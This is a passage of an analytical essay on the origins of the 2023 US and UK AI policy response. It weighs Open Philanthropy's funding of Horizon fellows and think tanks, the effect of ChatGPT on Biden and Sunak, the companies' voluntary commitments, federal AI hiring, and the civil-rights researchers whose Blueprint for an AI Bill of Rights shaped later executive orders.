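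Zwetsloot and Levine denied that anyone screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico countered with a Google document from August 2022 in which the foundation said it was open to people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". In the same document, the foundation praised "ideological diversity" and said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview, so the document is rather weak evidence of screening.

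The foundation's public calls for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, were blunter. In 2021, apart from the right level of seniority, the first quality Open Philanthropy listed was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present. A year later Open Philanthropy (2022) still asked for "sufficient alignment" but replaced the longtermist wording with the foundation's priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks".

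The project team, posting on the forum as Technology Policy Fellowship, explained that the first application form also asked for a short statement on how the applicant's interests and plans fitted the foundation's goals. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from August 2021, someone asked how the fellowship differed from TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships. The team replied that the experience would be much the same, but that one difference was in selection, because the team was "particularly excited" about fellows who shared the foundation's focus on long-term implications.

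The fellows who were in Washington when Politico published its article came from the first two cohorts, which were recruited through these calls. The denial is true of them only if read narrowly, in the sense that a person can care about AI risk as a subject without believing any given prediction about it. Levine's statement that the foundation took no active part in screening may also be accurate if Zwetsloot's team chose the fellows, but the team was applying criteria published in the funder's name.

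The people Open Philanthropy chose were more varied than its criteria suggest. The 2022 cohort had ten fellows in AI and five in biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy, ten of the fifteen went to think tanks, three to agencies and only two to Congress. Three fellows list earlier work at institutes devoted to existential or long-term risk in the biographies it published. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that held a Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023 to draw attention back to civil rights. Biographies are weak evidence of people's opinions, but a funder that wanted only believers in AI catastrophe is unlikely to have chosen this group.

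### What Politico found and what it inferred

Politico's reporters established who paid Horizon's fellows, which offices the fellows worked in, and how Open Philanthropy was connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their sources were Horizon's website, Open Philanthropy's web pages, interviews, an email from RAND and photographs taken inside a closed Senate forum. They found Horizon fellows working for the three senators who worked most closely with Schumer on AI, for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan, and in three federal departments. Little of this has been disputed since.

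Politico had less evidence for the article's larger claim, that the network was "pushing policymakers to put AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda". It wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", citing the fellowship's job description and pictures of two fellows at the forum, but it identified no provision that a fellow had written. Senator Todd Young's staff said their fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's staff would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

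Other outlets soon told the story more strongly. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", and treated the foundation as an arm of Silicon Valley. "Covertly" goes too far, because the foundation published its grants and its fellows' names, although a busy legislator might well have been unaware of both.

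### Four objections and the replies

Deborah Raji of Berkeley thought that the focus on catastrophe would produce the wrong policies, such as licensing, which she said would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would put special costs on companies "that already have vast resources" and leave start-ups and independent researchers alone. They could both be right, since under a high threshold small developers would need no licence until they tried to compete with OpenAI. Still, it is hard to see licensing as a plan ordered by the donor's companies, because Altman supported it but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark came out against it in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners".

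Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the talk of catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and worried that lawmakers did not know who was paying for the advice they received. Jeffrey Hiday of RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI, and that RAND's rules keep funders from influencing its findings. CSET said that it chose its own research and that some of its staff concentrated on present harms. These replies are reasonable for research, since a think tank can publish on both subjects. But Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which has time for few AI bills. He also said that Eric Schmidt's network had used the "same playbook", which makes the method look less specific to effective altruism.

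Tim Stretton of POGO made the harshest accusation. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress", he said, and called it a conflict of interest. This treats a foundation as if it were the industry, mostly because Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic. Levine called the idea that anyone involved was after money "misguided", and Moskovitz pledged to put all returns from the investment back into his philanthropy. The pledge addresses private gain, but the foundation would still benefit from a more valuable Anthropic because it would have more money to give away. Greed is still a poor explanation of the foundation's motive, since it was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

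David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the layers between donor and fellow. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent. Levine and Zwetsloot stressed that Horizon was separate, and pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also pay for fellows. That comparison is a fair answer to people who object to any outside pay, but not to Skaggs, who wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon could have met his objection more easily than any other.

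Horizon's broader defence is that government needed the help. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, later one of the fellowships' main critics, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Zwetsloot told Politico that he would prefer permanent in-house experts, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering the staff, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

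The shortage of AI specialists was real, and it explains why offices of both parties took fellows. But it also strengthens the critics' case in one respect. A fellow who is an office's only AI specialist has more influence than the same fellow would have on a well-staffed committee, so it matters more who selected them.

### How beliefs spread without instructions

CSET is the best case for checking whether money affected what people said, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the first grant. In 2019 the foundation wrote that Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It nevertheless gave CSET the larger of its 2021 grants after he moved to the White House, and once he was running RAND it gave him about $30 million in one year to spend at his discretion. These grants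 show whom a donor chose, and why, about as clearly as a grant record can.

The donor's influence is much harder to find in CSET's conclusions. In 2019 the foundation said it worried that national-security officials confused technological superiority with safety. CSET then wrote largely about competition with China, and its most influential proposal was to keep China behind in chipmaking. The foundation also listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might encourage regulation of AI, which it feared could be "premature" and harmful. By 2023 Matheny and Scharre, who had both received the foundation's money, were recommending licences for advanced AI. They were not repeating what the donor had believed when it first funded them, though the donor and the experts may have changed their minds together as the models improved, or one side may have persuaded the other.

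Funding can also matter by bringing an expert's existing opinion to a larger audience. The foundation took its view of technological superiority from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had written for CNAS. The foundation then paid for outreach that brought the report to more readers.

For *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography of the AI safety community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues observed web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions to study how such opinions circulate. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that the community draws influence from close networks and a shared vocabulary, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where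 the researchers worked, adds that members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing voice in the debate.

This works through ordinary choices. A student joins a reading group, takes career advice from people in the movement, posts work on a forum where other members judge it, and applies for a grant or a fellowship. At each stage, people who already share certain assumptions decide who looks promising. Someone who questions those assumptions will probably get fewer opportunities, even if no one punishes them. The fellowship fitted this pattern. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to enlarge the community working on both US policy and its own longtermist priorities, and that fellows' "continuing social ties" would be important after they left.

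Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same closeness from the inside. Safety researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco area are often friends, housemates or couples, and the article warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible and is slight evidence that the foundation's money does not keep grantees from publishing criticism.

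An ethnography of this kind can explain why many people arrived in Washington with similar views, even though no one had instructed them. It cannot measure their effect on officials, and it fits the safety researchers better than CSET's China analysts, several of whom had come from the intelligence agencies. Civil-rights researchers probably also have tight networks and their own vocabulary, but Raji complained that the other side had more money and was "much more coordinated".

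### The charge moves to the right

Most of the critics in 2023 wanted stricter rules on the AI industry, but by 2025 the loudest wanted fewer rules. Cruz complained in 2024 that fellows were shaping policy for their funders' benefit, which was still close to Stretton's complaint. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went much further, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with $1 billion of "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

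Sacks took the sum from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy is by far the largest. Her total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, so it includes technical research as well as advocacy. As proof that the money had an effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show what a foundation achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better point when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This suggests that the money has worked poorly if it was meant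 to make the public fear extinction.

In 2025 the Washington Examiner made a different complaint, that Horizon's fellows were helping to keep advanced chips from China. It found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mention export controls, and noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Politico had argued the same way two years earlier, pointing to a fellow's placement and then to a bill on a related subject. The Examiner also reported facts that fit poorly with the idea of a partisan plot. Nine fellows had gone to Republican offices and six to Democratic ones, the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some, and some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

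So critics accuse the same network of protecting the leading AI companies and of turning the country against them. Both accusations could be true only if the network's policies helped the leading companies while hurting everyone else, and neither group of critics has tried to show that.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation has continued to fund work on advanced AI, putting in more than $205 million since January 2024 by Transformer's count. Moskovitz has transferred his Anthropic stake to a nonprofit vehicle. This reduces the concern about personal profit after the transfer, but he still held the shares in 2023, when the fellows and think tanks were advising Congress.

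### Whether the money changed policy

The foundation hoped to affect what governments did. It justified CSET's first grant by saying that good advice could make a difference to government action, and in the AMA it said that much of the fellowship's value came from starting people on careers that included time in government. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, welcomed the 2021 money by telling The Hoya that "we've actually been impacting how things are going". Organisations have an incentive to sound effective when they thank a donor and modest when a reporter asks about undue influence, so neither kind of statement is strong evidence of how much influence they had.

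The most direct sign of an effect in Politico's article is a remark by Senator Mitt Romney, who said after a September 2023 hearing that Jeff Alstott of RAND and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that he was already afraid. The testimony may have made him more willing to act, but Congress did not adopt licensing, the policy that critics tied most closely to the network. If it had, Altman would also have been partly responsible, because he had asked Congress for licences himself.

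## The view that leaders, companies and new recruits did the work

In *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a Wired profile of President Biden's science adviser, Levy (2024) wrote, "This all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world." People who explain the 2023 response this way give think tanks and their donors little credit or blame. In their account, ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, released on 14 March, made voters and politicians want action. Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose to respond, and the companies offered terms they could accept. Governments then hired technical people who had never worked in policy.

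The view's main strength is timing. Buchanan and his colleagues had been in the White House since 2021, but the broad response did not come until after ChatGPT's release.

### How AI reached the president's desk

In the spring of 2023, an aide in the Oval Office asked ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling about New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. Levy dates the demonstration to March, while *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Diamond's CNN report from that June, puts it in early April. Biden was impressed and told his aides that AI should be a top priority. According to Diamond, this had been clear in the West Wing for weeks.

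Jeff Zients, who knew the technology business well, had become chief of staff in February. Several people familiar with the work credited him with speeding it up, and senior officials were soon meeting two or three times a week. Some outside advisers told CNN they had previously worried that the administration was neglecting AI. Their worry is some evidence against the view that the experts already in the administration were enough.

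Biden's tone changed quickly. On 4 April he told his science advisers that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, as Miller (2023) reported. A month later he told company chiefs that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". When he reviewed the executive order in October, a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes ran to 70, according to Fortune (2023), and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Barack Obama advised on the order and contacted industry leaders, ABC News reported. Aides have good reason to describe a president as curious and engaged, so these stories need some discounting, and the sudden increase in meetings is better evidence.

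### Who started what, March to July

| Date | Event | Who started it | Known part of a policy organisation founded before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | FLI, founded in 2014, published it |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says he has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers | Hinton | None |
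| 4 May | Vice President Harris and senior officials meet the chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google | White House | None among the listed participants |
| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a Senate subcommittee and proposes licences | Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee | None |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Downing Street | None in the official account |
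| 30 May | One-sentence statement on the "risk of extinction from AI" | Center for AI Safety | The center, founded in 2022, organised it |
| 20 June | Biden meets eight experts in San Francisco | White House | Advocacy groups attended |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments | White House, with the companies | None signed, but a former CSET researcher was advising the White House |

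Politicians called the official meetings, and organisations that already worked on AI risk produced the two most prominent public warnings. So the pressure on governments in those months was more than a spontaneous reaction to a chatbot.

The dates limit how much the warnings can explain. The extinction statement came out almost two months after the Oval Office demonstration, too late to have put AI on Biden's agenda. The pause letter came out closer to the demonstration, but if Diamond is right that there were weeks of earlier interest, White House staff were probably paying attention before the letter appeared. No government adopted the pause the letter called for.

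In Britain, too, the extinction statement came after the change in official language. Sunak's government published a white paper on 29 March that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. Eight weeks later, six days before the extinction statement, Downing Street listed existential threats among the risks that Sunak had discussed with the company chiefs.

Sunak then took a larger risk by calling a summit. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy. Gill also thought Sunak was sincere, because the summit was unlikely to win many votes. Either motive makes the summit a personal decision, but neither explains why it focused on catastrophic risk rather than, say, jobs.

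### The voluntary commitments

Negotiations over the July commitments began with the meeting on 4 May. The official readout, White House (2023), lists ten officials and four chief executives. They discussed how open companies should be with policymakers and the public, how to evaluate the safety of AI systems, and how to protect them from attack. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the administration had called in the chief executives to talk about the need for commitments and then "worked with them" until July.

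The companies promised to test their systems' security before release, publish reports on what the systems can and cannot do, and develop a way of marking AI-made sound and images, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They also agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as core intellectual property. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) reported that independent experts would carry out some of the "red-teaming", the deliberate search for weaknesses in a system.

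These terms were easy to accept because there was no penalty for breaking them. The companies may also have been following most of them already, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When researchers scored sixteen companies two years later, the average was 52 percent, and eleven got zero for securing model weights, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. Only seven companies signed in July 2023, so the average is weak evidence about any one of them. But it does suggest that some companies could accept the terms because nobody would enforce them, not because they were already following them.

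The commitments still influenced policy abroad. The G7 countries issued a code of conduct for AI developers on the day Biden signed his executive order, and Buchanan told CSIS that the code was "built heavily" on the commitments. AI companies had helped to negotiate those commitments, so this is probably the best evidence that the companies influenced the content of the response as well as its pace.

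The White House wanted more than the companies had offered. On the day of the announcement, Zients told Axios that the government needed new laws to hold the industry accountable.

Three days later, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the commitments "a valuable first step" towards binding rules. He was commenting as an outsider on a deal that others had made. But Buchanan, formerly of CSET, had become Biden's special adviser on AI in June, while officials and companies were still working on the text, so think tanks had a former colleague on the government's side even though they were not signatories.

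Reed, who led the work on both the commitments and the executive order, had a different background. He had been Biden's chief of staff during the vice-presidency, and from 2015 to 2020 he worked with Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, according to its *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. The group was announcing his return, so it had an incentive to describe his role as large, but his earlier work with it is not in doubt. Leaders have networks too, and Reed's had formed around social media and child safety.

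### Researchers inside the companies

The companies may deserve credit for the terms, but it is still unclear who inside them did the thinking. The largest companies relied on experienced lawyers and politicians. A photograph in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) shows the companies' representatives at the July ceremony, including Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs; Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; and Nick Clegg of Meta, a former British deputy prime minister. None of these three came from the AI policy think tanks.

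The specialist laboratories, by contrast, had drawn people from AI policy research groups. Miles Brundage moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to OpenAI in 2018. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, joined DeepMind in 2021, and Jade Leung left GovAI for OpenAI. Helen Toner of CSET joined OpenAI's board in 2021. Others moved the other way, including Remco Zwetsloot, who went from OpenAI to CSET.

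These people were writing together well before ChatGPT. In April 2020 Brundage was the lead author of a report on how AI developers could make their safety claims checkable. His dozens of co-authors included Toner and Saif Khan of CSET, Scharre of CNAS, Dafoe, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They recommended that developers run red-team exercises, pay outsiders to find flaws and share information about incidents. The July 2023 commitments contain similar measures. The report may not have been the source, since red-teaming is an old practice in computer security and OpenAI had used it on GPT-4. But a company that proposed such measures in 2023 could have been repeating what its own staff had written with think-tank researchers three years earlier.

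Defenders of the view can reply that a researcher who joins a company works for the company. The reply has some merit, since Clark, Scharre and Matheny shared a background but had different employers in 2023, when Clark opposed the licences that the other two recommended.

Even so, it is hard to separate company from network at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, was one of the four companies at the White House on 4 May, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board at the time. The distinction is much clearer for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The companies have not said which of their staff worked on which commitment, so the credit can't be divided more finely.

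The promise to publish reports on each system also has mixed origins. Buchanan described these reports, sometimes called model cards, as "a big idea that came out of civil society". Most of the researchers who proposed model cards in a 2019 paper worked at Google. Deborah Raji, one of the co-authors, later became a prominent critic of the focus on catastrophe.

### The federal hiring drive

The executive order of October 2023 also started a recruitment campaign, the National AI Talent Surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to Biden, describes how it worked. Applicants could find federal AI jobs on one website, ai.gov. The personnel office let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for six kinds of job. It also let them make temporary appointments of up to four years to carry out the order. Three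 existing programmes for bringing technologists into government also took on AI specialists.

In the month after the order, AI-related applications to these programmes rose by an average of 288 percent compared with earlier periods.

The number who were hired is less certain, because officials have given quite different figures.

| Source | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Tech Talent Task Force | 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | More than 172 |
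| Federal News Network | To July 2024 | More than 200 |
| Buchanan, speaking in June 2024 | So far | "Hundreds", with thousands expected by the end of 2024 or 2025 |
| White House | To October 2024 | More than 250 |
| Buchanan, speaking in late 2025 | 2023 and 2024 | "Probably more than a thousand people" |

The July figure comes from Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* and the October one from the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Buchanan's later estimate, which he gave to ChinaTalk, is about four times the official total for the campaign's first year. A late rush is unlikely to explain the gap, because hiring seems to have slowed after March 2024 and Time still put the total at more than 200 in April 2025.

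Buchanan may have counted more people, since his period includes the ten months before the order and he may have included the Defense Department. The task force left that department out of its figure for planned hires, but noted separately that the department planned to hire over 2,500 people for AI and related work by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. If Buchanan counted Pentagon hires that the official total missed, a thousand is quite possible. But the 2,500 were planned hires, not actual ones, and his "probably" suggests that he was estimating from memory. The official figure of more than 250 is safer for the campaign itself.

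Most of these recruits arrived after Biden had signed the order, so they could not have shaped the response. Many were not hired to work on frontier AI. The task force's count included data scientists, but also product managers, lawyers and recruiters in supporting roles. The Department of Homeland Security wanted fifty technologists for tasks such as easing air travel and strengthening border security. The hiring was a serious attempt to help the government use AI well, rather than to decide what OpenAI may release.

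The US AI Safety Institute is a more relevant case, and its best-known recruit, Paul Christiano, fits the view badly. Buchanan cited him as proof that the government could attract people who had invented basic techniques in AI. Christiano was new to government, but he came from an old network. He had led safety research at OpenAI and had been prominent among AI safety researchers for years. The same doubt applies to the technical recruits of Britain's taskforce.

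Several agencies also told OPM that they were still filling AI jobs partly through older routes, such as fellowships and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The task force called assignments under the act "excellent, but underutilized" and suggested that Biden encourage more of them.

Most of the new staff had left by April 2025. That month, former officials told Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that the new administration had fired them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced US Tech Force, a programme to recruit 1,000 people with the help of more than a dozen companies, including Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025).

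### From alarm to particular measures

The view explains much less well why governments chose these measures. Biden's alarm can explain some of them. Buchanan remembers that the president saw a faked video of himself and couldn't tell it was fake, which is an obvious reason to want labels on AI-made content. But a Springsteen parody wouldn't lead a president to worry about stolen model weights, or about chatbots that help someone make a biological weapon. Somebody had to explain those dangers to him and suggest what to do about them.

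The companies were one possible source. Their influence fits what was left out, since they could accept outside testing but not a six-month halt to their work. It explains less about what was included. When Zients named the main dangers to Axios in July, he listed biosecurity and cyberattacks alongside consumer scams, privacy and discrimination. A company trying to limit its obligations is unlikely to have volunteered the whole list.

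Officials also drew on the government's own documents. In the readout of the May meeting, they asked the companies to act in line with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. White House officials called the *Blueprint* a foundation for their approach. They had published it in early October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, and it dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions.

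## The view that civil-rights researchers prepared the ground and were pushed aside

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* came from a second group of outside experts who had joined the government before ChatGPT's release. Most were academics who studied how automated systems discriminate against people or invade their privacy. Several worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and three advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law.

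Supporters of the civil-rights researchers make two claims about 2023. The first is that the researchers had laid the groundwork by writing down what the government should require of AI. The second is that people warning of catastrophe then took the attention and the seats at meetings that the researchers had earned. The first claim is fairly easy to check against later official texts. The second is harder to check, because a group can lose influence in Congress while its ideas are still gaining support in the agencies.

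### The researchers and their posts

The sociologist Alondra Nelson was the most senior of them. She was OSTP's first deputy director for science and society. According to the White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022), her task was to bring social science, including attention to inequality, into federal science policy. COSSA's *Nelson to Depart OSTP Post* says she also ran the office for several months in 2022, after its director, Eric Lander, left amid reports of workplace bullying.

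The other details below come from Brown University (2022), the FTC, the trade publication MeriTalk, Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, and Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021).

| Person | Came from | Government post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alondra Nelson | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton; earlier Columbia University | OSTP deputy director for science and society | Appointed January 2021; left 10 February 2023 |
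| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Brown University | OSTP adviser | 15 months, ending shortly before 4 October 2022 |
| Sorelle Friedler | Haverford College | OSTP assistant director for data and democracy | In post October 2022; gone by October 2023 |
| Rashida Richardson | Northeastern University; earlier AI Now Institute | OSTP senior policy adviser for data and democracy | Hired July 2021 or later; gone by October 2023 |
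| Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West | AI Now Institute, New York University | FTC senior advisers on AI | Announced 19 November 2021; Kak's term ended in 2022 |

AI Now studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that make it. The FTC placed the three AI Now researchers in an informal "AI Strategy Group". Unlike OSTP, which can only advise, the FTC can take companies to court. Bloomberg Law read the appointments as a likely sign of more regulatory interest in technologies such as facial recognition. Advisers seldom sign a commission's decisions, so the three researchers' influence there is hard to judge.

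The civil-rights researchers were an expert network too. Richardson had directed policy research at AI Now until 2020, so OSTP and the FTC both drew on the same small institute. The researchers also entered government much as Buchanan did, as academics with jobs to go back to. Friedler took leave from Haverford, and Nelson kept her chair at Princeton while she was in office.

### How OSTP made the Blueprint

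OSTP announced the project in October 2021, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). In the launch post *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) describe a year of panels, public listening sessions, meetings and a formal request for information. They say they heard from hundreds of people, including high school students, software engineers, chief executives and civil servants. They cite harms that had already happened: a student was wrongly accused of cheating by AI-enabled video surveillance, and Black patients missed kidney transplants after an AI system rated them as being at lower risk.

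OSTP published the document on 4 October 2022, with a technical companion on how to apply it. Its five principles, from White House OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, are:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before they deploy it and keep monitoring it, and they should be prepared not to deploy it at all.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Designers should check for unequal effects on groups that the law protects, and independent evaluators should report on the results.
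- **Data privacy.** Systems should collect only the data they strictly need and should ask permission in plain language.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can correct a mistake.

The first principle calls for testing before release, independent evaluation and attention to foreseeable misuse, which is close to what governments asked of frontier developers a year later. But the Blueprint covers a system only if it could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. That condition works well for software that screens tenants or job applicants but is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that has no particular use yet. The five principles also don't mention biological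 weapons or stolen model weights.

The Blueprint had no legal force. White House OSTP's *About this Document* calls it a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and that agencies need not follow. It adds that the principles do not limit any lawful activity by police, intelligence or defence agencies. The Blueprint's ideas could become binding only through an order, a rule or a law.

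### Where its words turned up again

On 16 February 2023, six days after Nelson left, Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity. It directed agencies to use AI in ways that advance equity and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined in nearly the same words as the Blueprint. The October 2023 executive order on AI and the budget office's March 2024 rules for federal agencies drew more from the Blueprint.

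| Subject | Blueprint, October 2022 | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as discrimination | "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" | Equity order, February 2023: "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" |
| Telling people | "notice that such systems are in use" | Executive order, October 2023: "providing notice of the use of AI" |
| Appeals | "timely human consideration and remedy" | Executive order, October 2023: "human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions" |
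| Opting out | "opt out from automated systems in favor of a human alternative" | Budget office rules, March 2024: "opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative" |

The executive order told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. It described these practices as "derived from" the Blueprint and the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the final rules, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension. The Blueprint itself was not binding, but within about eighteen months parts of it had become requirements across the civilian government.

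This is unusually direct evidence that researchers in office before ChatGPT shaped the content of the response, because the later text matches the wording of the earlier one and credits it. But they were not the only cause. Congress had already told the budget office in 2020 to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and President Trump had signed an order on trustworthy AI in government that December.

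Campaigners outside government also pushed for the Blueprint. In July 2023 Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023) asked the administration to apply it through the budget office's rules, with no exception for law enforcement. Senator Ed Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and other members of Congress wrote to the White House asking it to include the Blueprint's principles in the coming executive order, according to The Conversation's *Biden's executive order puts civil rights in the middle*. They probably would not have written if they had thought the principles were certain to be included.

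The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups, liked the budget office's draft memo. It wrote that the memo "centers equity and rights" and listed elements that officials should not dilute. But the rules had two large gaps. They covered federal agencies and did not directly regulate private landlords or employers, whereas the order's provisions on frontier models required companies to report to the government. They also exempted intelligence agencies and national-security systems. Civil-rights groups objected to that exemption, though the Blueprint had included a similar one.

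### Who had left by the autumn of 2023

*OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (White House OSTP, 2023) lists none of the four OSTP researchers. The programme for an October 3 event on the Blueprint (Data & Society, 2023) lists Nelson, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian as speakers, with their academic titles.

The timing makes it unlikely that the new interest in catastrophe drove them out. Venkatasubramanian's appointment had ended by the Blueprint's launch, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. By 15 November 2022, OSTP had also named a new chief of staff to replace the one who had overseen the launch, according to White House OSTP's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Announces New Chief* (2022). Nelson left ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, but she had served two years and was returning to academia, as experts on leave from universities usually do.

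OSTP also replaced them with people from the same field. In January 2023 Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, who studies how to audit algorithms, took over Friedler's title. Burgan of MeriTalk reported his arrival and that of Rebecca Wexler, a Berkeley law professor who was to work on technology in the criminal justice system. Deirdre Mulligan, also of Berkeley, became principal deputy chief technology officer and directed the National AI Initiative Office during 2023 and 2024, according to a biographical note in Mulligan and Bamberger (2025). Ami Fields-Meyer, who had co-written the launch post, was still on the staff in October 2023.

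The group did lose seniority. Nelson, one of its members, ran OSTP for part of 2022, and her successors on AI and civil rights ranked lower. Buchanan, meanwhile, rose. OSTP's October 2023 list still has him as an assistant director, like Mislove, but by then he was also Biden's special adviser on AI and worked from the chief of staff's office. In April 2023, two months after Nelson left government, a podcast episode about the Blueprint was titled *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* (2023).

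### Who got into the meetings

Civil-rights groups had access to the White House, but later than the companies and on different terms. Vice President Harris met consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders in the week of 13 July, ten weeks after the White House meeting with company chiefs. Shortly afterwards, the companies announced the voluntary commitments they had negotiated with officials. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) lists ten leaders, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference and Liz Shuler of the union federation AFL-CIO. The leaders described women who had lost out on job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers were watching them. Officials reaffirmed the Blueprint and everyone agreed that more work was urgently needed, but the readout mentions no text for the visitors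 to negotiate.

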